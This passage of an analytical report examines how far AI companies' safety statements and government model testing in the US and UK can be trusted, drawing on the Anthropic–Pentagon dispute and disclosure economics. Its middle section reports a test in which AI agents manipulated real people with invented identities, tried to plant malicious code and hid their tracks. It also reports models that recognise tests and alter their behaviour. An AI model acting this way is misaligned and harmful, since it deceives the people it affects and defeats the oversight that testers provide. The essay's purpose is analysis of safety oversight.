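- On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation. One of his grounds was Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract to say that they were "very close".

Amodei's refusal was partly a safety announcement, because he was warning a customer that his product wasn't reliable enough for a job the customer wanted it to do. Listeners have the most reason to believe this kind of warning. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In a brief to the court, 38 people working in AI said the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

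The government's power to punish mattered much more than its power as a customer. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic expected the full ban to cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

The Pentagon had an arguable case for changing suppliers. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. That freedom doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

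On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive, and rejected the free speech claim. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. Anthropic has asked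 the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The courts therefore disagree about whether this was illegal retaliation, but other developers have seen that publicly refusing the Pentagon can have far worse consequences than losing a contract. Michael, who wrote the memo, is now building the system those developers are to use to report their failures.

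Anthropic also showed that a company can resist. It refused despite the deadline, sued, and kept publishing warnings, including Amodei's essays in September and November. The government still wanted its technology, and by April news outlets reported that the NSA had started using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. But a company that gives in quietly leaves no court record. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and an outsider can't tell whether they had none or chose not to mention them.

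### Whether anyone suppressed the December findings

The dispute with Anthropic was over how the military could use a model, so it doesn't show that officials have made a developer hide a discovery. The argument that officials suppressed a discovery in December therefore depends on what happened with the encryption findings, and most of that has an innocent explanation.

Keeping an attack secret protects everyone who hasn't yet replaced the vulnerable system, so an honest agency and one that hoped to exploit the methods would both want them withheld. The public warning is better evidence of an agency's motives, because an agency that wanted to keep using a weakness would be unlikely to tell people to abandon the systems that contain it. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and that the companies welcomed it.

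The timing leaves some room for doubt, because the labs had been talking to the government since the summer and the public heard nothing until December. By then rumours had circulated for a week and silence was getting harder to maintain. The delay may have been needed to check the mathematics and prepare guidance, since two researchers took nearly a month to confirm just one of Anthropic's July attacks. It could also have given the NSA a few more months to read other people's messages. Outsiders can't rule that out without the dates of discovery, which the labs are withholding.

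The case for suppression would be stronger if there were signs that a lab had wanted to tell the public more and the NSA had stopped it to protect its own spying. Neither lab has made that complaint. The consultation they acknowledge could reflect pressure or ordinary caution. The labs' behaviour can't settle the matter if believers in the theory would count a complaint as support and also count silence as support, on the grounds that a frightened company wouldn't complain. The evidence then has to come from somewhere else, as it did for Dual_EC_DRBG, where it came from a leak six years after Shumow and Ferguson had shown how the back door could work.

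## The view that working with government makes safety claims more reliable

Private consultations between developers and government may be the best way for anyone outside a company to check its most serious claims, although they also make critics suspect the NSA of censorship. Supporters of close ties argue that government testers know things a developer doesn't and can examine models that nobody else outside the company sees. Telling officials about a danger early also gives defenders time to prepare.

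How much danger a model adds depends partly on what attackers can already do. If a model finds a way into the software that runs a power grid, intelligence agencies are far more likely than the developer to know whether hostile states had already found it. Trump's June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

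Keeping tests secret also stops models from learning the answers, which happens when tests circulate widely, as Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI points out in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and withheld the data so that models could not train on it. Scale still published the results in October. Models got about half the questions right, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Testers can therefore publish results while keeping the questions secret, although foreign spies might use a published score on a classified hacking test to decide which model to steal.

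Few people can catch a mistake in classified testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory could check the tests while keeping them classified, because they already have secure facilities.

A simpler argument is that government testers get more access than the public does. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. From the public version, a tester mostly learns how well the safeguards work, and much less about what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed them.

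The best example of early notice is the encryption work, which the labs raised with the NSA and CAISI months before the public heard of it. When the NSA issued its warning, it also gave companies specific guidelines, according to VandeHei.

Developers also take a bigger risk if they lie about a model that government scientists have tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false reassurance would earn a company $100 million but cost it $1 billion if customers found out. The lie is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent, and a government tester with its own access to the model could raise that chance well above 10 percent. But the company loses the $1 billion only if customers find out. If the tester tells only officials, and they only cancel a $50 million contract, the company still comes out ahead even if officials catch it every time.

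### The testing agreements since 2023

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced at the Bletchley Park summit that governments and leading companies had agreed on a plan for testing new models. The public summary contained no clear promise to hand over models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

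In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it and its new American counterpart had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart on suggestions for the companies. The agreements were voluntary, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasts them with SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have penalised companies for violations.

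The Trump administration changed the American institute's name to CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had changed it again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their existing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

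Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

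The June order provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a developer releases a covered model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't require officials to publish their results. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the access comes with nondisclosure requirements. It isn't publicly known whether a company can veto publication, but the White House evidently can. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

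The rules are also secret. A White House official said in August that the framework was finished and unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that company representatives went to Washington to review it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September and reached an agreement with the government that month. But by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

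A developer can formally refuse to take part in the voluntary scheme, but the government has other powers. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The department gave the company ninety minutes to comply and relied on an export-control power that it had never used on access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on the models' security. A developer thinking of leaving the scheme would have to consider whether the department might do the same to its models.

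### CAISI and the UK institute compared

The money and staffing figures in this table come mainly from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Serves as companies' main government contact for testing; also tests foreign models | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
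| Legal powers | None, and no statute sets out its role | No direct regulatory powers |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million this year from a loan | About eight times CAISI's regular $10 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Roughly 100 |
| Director | None permanent; the head of NIST is acting director | Henry de Zoete |
| Publication | Stopped publishing model reviews in June 2026 | Still publishes, including about its own mistakes |

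Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model or delay a release. They differ more in how much their governments listen to them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June suspension, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. Advisers and business leaders with access to Trump, including Sacks, fought over the decision instead.

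The argument that working with government makes safety claims more reliable assumes that official announcements reflect the judgment of government scientists. If politicians settle the safety question among themselves, the scientists' expertise does not make the announcement more reliable.

CAISI has skilled people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but it has struggled to keep them. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because officials distrusted his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Worries about the revolving door are reasonable, but an agency that rejects everyone who has worked at a frontier developer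 will have few experts left to hire.

Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think a closer connection to Trump might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. As long as CAISI publishes no reviews, outsiders can't compare its findings with what officials announce.

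### What government testers have found

According to The Star, by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. AISI tells the companies about the gaps, and they try to fix them and then report back. The developers also publish some of these findings. OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that the British tests are more than a formality, though the companies choose how to describe the flaws.

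In August, AISI itself published a much more alarming result. Its *Incident Report* concerns tests in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. The testers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare an old version of the network with a new one. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour. The investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

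In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

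Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs (3 percent), so the other nine runs must be among Mythos 5's 43 (21 percent). The runs weren't independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The figures therefore show what Mythos 5 could do under these conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do it.

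OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The incident added to those accounts because AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. AISI named both models and gave the number of actions for each.

AISI also acknowledged that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its limits. It said that nobody was monitoring the runs with purpose-built tools, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It said it planned an independent review by METR. A tester that wanted only to please its partners or protect its reputation would probably have published less. But the malicious code had appeared on a public website, so keeping quiet would have risked exposure.

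CAISI's best-known published reviews are a weaker test of its independence. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, and cited CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The 2025 review found significant security flaws. Senator Ted Budd praised this work for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI didn't need the company's goodwill to test them, and the administration had no reason to mind the result. The findings may well be correct, but they are little evidence of whether CAISI would publish equally bad news about an American partner.

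### When testers depend on goodwill

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

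Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is legitimate, but it means AISI can lose access because of a third party's wishes, even if it has a good relationship with the developers.

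Retaliation for honest testing doesn't explain well why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, even though it did so only weeks after AISI had reported on Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the model from every foreign organisation, and OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, although the incident report had also named OpenAI's model.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

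A tester in that position has a reason to soften its findings. There is no direct evidence that AISI has done so, and the August report is evidence against it. The pressure would be hardest to detect in smaller decisions, such as calling a flaw "moderate" or agreeing to leave it out until the company has fixed it.

Even a tester with secure access and no wish to please anyone could endorse a dangerous model by mistake. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's internal settings and training records doesn't solve this. AISI couldn't establish when the agents in its July tests understood that they were acting in the real world. If a model behaved well only because it recognised a government test, the developer and the tester could both announce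 in good faith that it was safe.

Publishing the evidence would help to catch such mistakes because more people could examine it. OpenAI and outside evaluators published their accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks. Protect Democracy complained that the evaluators studying that failure could not know whether the government's secret framework tested for it.

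## When a statement from an interested source should be believed

Sacks, the AI Now Institute and the people who suspect the NSA disagree about who is steering whom, but they all reason that listeners should believe a statement less when the speaker has an interest in it. How much less depends on how often the speaker would have made the same statement if it were false. Given estimates of the relevant probabilities, readers can calculate the answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

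### A reassurance and an endorsement

Suppose a company announces that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The numbers here are invented. Before the announcement, a listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that this is true. The company would make the announcement 95 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, perhaps because its tests missed something or because it wants to sell the model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true is now:

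0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.665 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.79

Out of 10,000 such models, 7,000 are safe, and the company calls 6,650 of those safe. It also calls 1,800 of the 3,000 dangerous ones safe. Of its 8,450 reassurances, 6,650 are true, so hearing one should raise a listener's confidence that a model is safe only slightly, from 70 to 79 percent.

Suppose a government agency endorses the reassurance. If the agency runs its own tests, and endorses 90 percent of true reassurances and 20 percent of false ones, it endorses 5,985 true ones and 360 false ones. The listener should then be 94 percent confident that an endorsed reassurance is true.

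If an agency copies the company's conclusion half the time and tests properly the other half, it endorses 95 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. Its endorsement raises confidence only to 85 percent. An agency that always copies endorses every claim, so its endorsement provides no evidence.

| What the listener has heard | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 percent |
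| The company's reassurance | 79 percent |
| The reassurance, endorsed by an agency that always copies | 79 percent |
| The reassurance, endorsed by an agency that copies half the time | 85 percent |
| The reassurance, endorsed by an independent agency | 94 percent |
| The reassurance, rejected by either of the agencies that test | 32 percent |

In the last row, a rejection from the agency that copies half the time is exactly as strong evidence as one from the independent agency, because it rejects a claim only when it has done its own testing. However, it catches half as many false claims. So people with good reason to call an agency captured should still listen when it contradicts a company.

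An agency that uses the company's tests can't independently confirm its claims, because the agency's results inherit any flaw in those tests. Agreement from more parties that rely on the company's work doesn't make a statement more credible, which is why the number of parties that agreed with the labs' joint statement in December was weak evidence for it.

Much of the argument over capture is about what share of false claims an agency would endorse. Nobody has measured that share for CAISI or the UK institute. The nearest substitute is a record of times the agency published something a partner would rather it hadn't. The UK institute has at least one good example, its August report on Mythos 5. CAISI's best-known critical reviews concern a Chinese company that wasn't its partner.

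When a company that mainly wants to sell its model warns about that model, the warning alone should make a listener much more confident that the danger is real. Agreement from an independent agency should add to that confidence, unlike agreement from a source that only repeats the company's claim. Agreement counts most when it comes from an agency that approved the model last month, because agreeing means admitting a mistake. If the company would gain from rules that keep rivals out, the listener has to rely more on the agency, but that doesn't help if the agency got its facts from the company.

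Whether to act on a warning depends on what the precaution costs and what loss it could prevent, as well as on how likely the warning is to be true. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. A hospital can sensibly replace old encryption because of a warning it thinks is probably exaggerated, but the same warning would be a poor reason to shut down an industry.

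### What talk can convey when it costs nothing

In the example above, the company's habits are fixed. A real company chooses its words based on how it expects people to react, and people know this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who both reason this way, in a setting where the message itself has no direct effect on either of them. In the model, the speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and the listener learns less from the message as their interests diverge.

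The standard example, which *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through for students, fits a safety announcement quite well. In it, a model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants the level of precautions to match the danger, while the company wants it lower by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual level and the one it wanted.

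With a bias of 0.1, the company can't credibly report the exact danger:

1. If people took its figures at face value, a company whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4.
2. People would learn to add 0.1, so the company would report 0.3, and so on. Exact figures would soon mean nothing.
3. Two vague messages can survive: "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". People respond with the middle of each range, which is 0.35 or 0.85.
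4. A company whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6. That is equally far from both responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. A company below 0.7 prefers the mild message and a company above 0.7 prefers the severe one, so neither has a reason to lie.

The company can credibly send *n* different messages only if 2 × *n* × (*n* − 1) × bias is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so two is the limit. With a bias of 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, which fails the condition. The company then makes the same announcement whatever it knows, and people rightly ignore it.

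The severe message covers a narrower range than the mild one. When a company that leans towards reassurance issues a warning, people can narrow the danger to the top 30 percent, but when it reassures them, they can narrow it only to the bottom 70 percent. If the bias grows to 0.2, the cut-off rises to 0.9, and the company warns about only the most dangerous tenth of models.

Dean adds that the words themselves don't matter, and that the speaker could use the names of football teams. Terms such as "critical" and "catastrophic" are informative only because a company uses them in some cases and not in others. Communication can fail even when the two sides have similar interests. If people have stopped listening, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, which gives people no reason to start listening again.

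The model assumes that people know the direction and size of the speaker's bias. People don't know this about AI developers, since a company may gain from alarm, calm or both at different times. The model also assumes that the speaker loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats that as one extreme and statements that can't be false as the other, with most real cases in between. A blog post about safety is near the first extreme. A share prospectus is much closer to the second, because investors can sue over a false one.

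### Delays as costly signals

A company can also make its statements more credible by giving something up. Dean explains that costs make a signal reliable when they differ between speakers, so that it is too expensive for insincere speakers to send. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a speaker who can visibly throw money away may be able to convey more information than one who can only talk.

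Delaying a new model appears to lose a company money, but it can also bring good publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs $500 million and that a sincere company values the extra safety at $300 million. If the publicity is worth $300 million, the sincere company will delay and a company that cares only about appearances won't, so outsiders can tell them apart. If the publicity is worth $600 million, both will delay, and outsiders will learn nothing about their motives.

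In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company was moving over 100 employees to security, safeguards and alignment, on top of dozens it had already reassigned. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he promised to extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

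The cost of the six-week delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1.3 billion a week. During the delay, the company loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If the model would have raised revenue by 10 percent (an invented figure), that comes to about $780 million in sales. Anthropic can afford that, since it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Permanently losing customers to a rival with a better model would hurt more, and outsiders can't estimate that loss.

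There are also several explanations that don't require much concern for humanity:

- Anthropic wanted to stop thieves stealing its model. Its prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one. The reason given there was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company interested only in profit would want that too.
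- The announcement may have helped the share price, which closed 15.9 percent higher that day. But the stock was recovering from a fall the week before, as The Business Times noted. An index provider was also adding it to global indexes at the close, which obliges some funds to buy. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.
- The project may simply have been running late. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Meanwhile Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

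Tech Trenches is scathing about the essay but still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it is awkward for Amodei because the evidence is strongest for the delay itself and for the reason that a selfish company would share. The evidence for the alignment work, which would show more concern for other people, comes mainly from the essay.

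However, no rule forced the delay. Firstpost reported in February that Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause training when safety measures fell behind. That makes the later decision more voluntary, but it also shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. Nor did Anthropic advertise a willingness to make sacrifices in its prospectus. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down how much the company would give up for safety, and as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic had reason to stress the sacrifice to the public and minimise it to investors.

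The delay is therefore modest evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is somewhat stronger evidence, since Amodei later wrote that it had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who see such announcements as marketing, because the company called Mythos too dangerous for the public and released a version with guardrails two months later. But a careful company would also hold a model back while building guardrails.

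The weakest signal is Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no provision for outside checks. The longer waiting period that Amodei wants written into law would be a far greater burden on the company.

OpenAI stopped some of its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the training being monitored.

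The last item, the monitoring expense, may be the most telling because it continues after a pause ends. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic. Any company whose software has just broken into somebody else's systems would want to secure its own, if only to avoid being sued. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework had also committed it to pausing development once a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and the company had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, presented that risk. Keeping an expensive promise makes the company's other written promises more believable, though it doesn't show a new concern for safety.

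Pressure from staff could also explain some of this. More than 1,100 employees of the leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI down. Some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter, according to a later report in Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI. A pause meant to keep researchers from leaving is still a real pause, and it is probably harder to fake than one meant for the public, since the researchers can see whether the work has stopped. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which halted some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models' break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

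None of this shows that Astra was safe when OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model critical for hacking and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, an earlier OpenAI model tried to 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Good behaviour in the tests Astra didn't recognise would still be some evidence of safety, but its written reasoning may not reveal which tests those were, because it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

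OpenAI later halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This was OpenAI's best signal because, unlike a postponed training run, which outsiders can't see, a halted rollout is visible to customers, and a competitor can take advantage of it the same day.

### What silence reveals

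Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, explain why people should usually take a company's silence as bad news. The argument applies to claims that the company can prove, where it can withhold the truth but can't lie.

Suppose an outside laboratory grades every model for safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely, and each company decides whether to publish its grade.

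1. If nobody published, people would assume an average grade of 3. Companies with a 4 or 5 would publish to show that they had done better.
2. People would then know that silent companies had a 1, 2 or 3, and would assume an average of 2. So companies with a 3 would publish.
3. Only grades 1 and 2 would remain, with an average of 1.5, so companies with a 2 would publish as well.

Only the companies with the worst grades stay silent, and everybody knows it. This holds only if people know that a company has a grade, publishing the grade costs nothing, and people think through why a company would stay silent.

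Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information they could reveal without harming the business. Dye argued that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

Secrecy rules hide bad companies in the same way. Suppose officials forbid half of the companies to publish, regardless of their grades. A silent company may then be a good one that isn't allowed to publish. In this example, companies that are free to publish will reveal a 3 or better and hide a 1 or 2. The average grade among all silent companies is about 2.6, so a company with the worst possible grade looks almost average, while a good company that has to stay silent looks worse than it is.

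Official secrecy protects a company with bad results most when it covers good and bad results alike. If officials suppressed only the dangerous results, and everybody knew this, people would again take silence as a sign of danger.

Before June, when CAISI was still publishing reviews, a sceptic could wonder why a particular American model didn't have one. Since the White House told CAISI to stop, people can't infer anything about a particular model from a missing review. The order itself might be a bad sign, but people can't tell which company to hold it against. The labs' refusal to date the December encryption discoveries is also hard to interpret. Ordinarily, people could assume that a lab that won't say when it found something was slow to report it. But these labs consulted the government on what to disclose, so they have a respectable excuse for withholding the dates, whether or not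 they were slow.

People are also less sceptical of silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a disclosure game of this sort. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback on how wrong they had been. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and the more they expected to get away with silence, the more they withheld. In an earlier version of the study, receivers did better after seeing how often senders with each quality score had disclosed it. The public has no such figures for AI developers, so it probably gives silent companies too much credit.

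### How audiences treat interested sources

Doctors discount claims from companies with something to sell. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or nobody as the trial's funder.

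The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. The odds were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government had. If half of the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, only about a third would be willing after an identical trial funded by industry.

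Some discount makes sense, because a summary leaves out much that a sponsor could have influenced. But the doctors marked down rigorous industry trials as well as sloppy ones. The funder should matter less in a large randomised trial, which leaves its sponsor less room to mislead. Readers of AI announcements could make the same mistake by discounting Anthropic's lattice papers, whose mathematics outsiders can check whatever the company's motives.

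Telling people about a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and advisers who could examine it closely suggested a figure. The experimenters paid some advisers when the guessers were accurate and others when they guessed high, and told only some guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

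| How the experimenters paid the adviser | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, without the guesser knowing | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high guesses, with the guesser knowing | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the conflict left advisers better off and guessers worse off. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, either to offset the discount they expected or because they felt that the guessers had been fairly warned.

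Openly admitting a commercial interest doesn't make an AI company's statements safe to rely on. The parallel isn't exact, since the student advisers had no reputation to protect, whereas a company does because it will have to make more announcements. The guessers also had an advantage over the public because they knew which way the advisers were biased.

Some listeners judge a speaker's honesty separately from his motives. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that after Amodei's September essay, the technology investor Gavin Baker wrote that Amodei was surely sincere, and also that his proposals would be good for his business in the long run. Olson also reports that the talk of a slowdown caused a dip in global markets the following Monday, so other investors seem to have taken it seriously. They may not have believed the danger was real, since an investor who thought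 the warnings were a ploy would also sell if the ploy looked likely to slow the industry down.

Companies sometimes avoid admitting doubt because they fear losing trust, but the evidence suggests this fear is exaggerated. Eurasia Review cites a 2020 study of 5,780 people across five experiments, which found that stating uncertainty generally reduced trust only slightly. The effect depended on how the researchers expressed the uncertainty. None of the experiments was about an encryption scare.

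### What the polls measure

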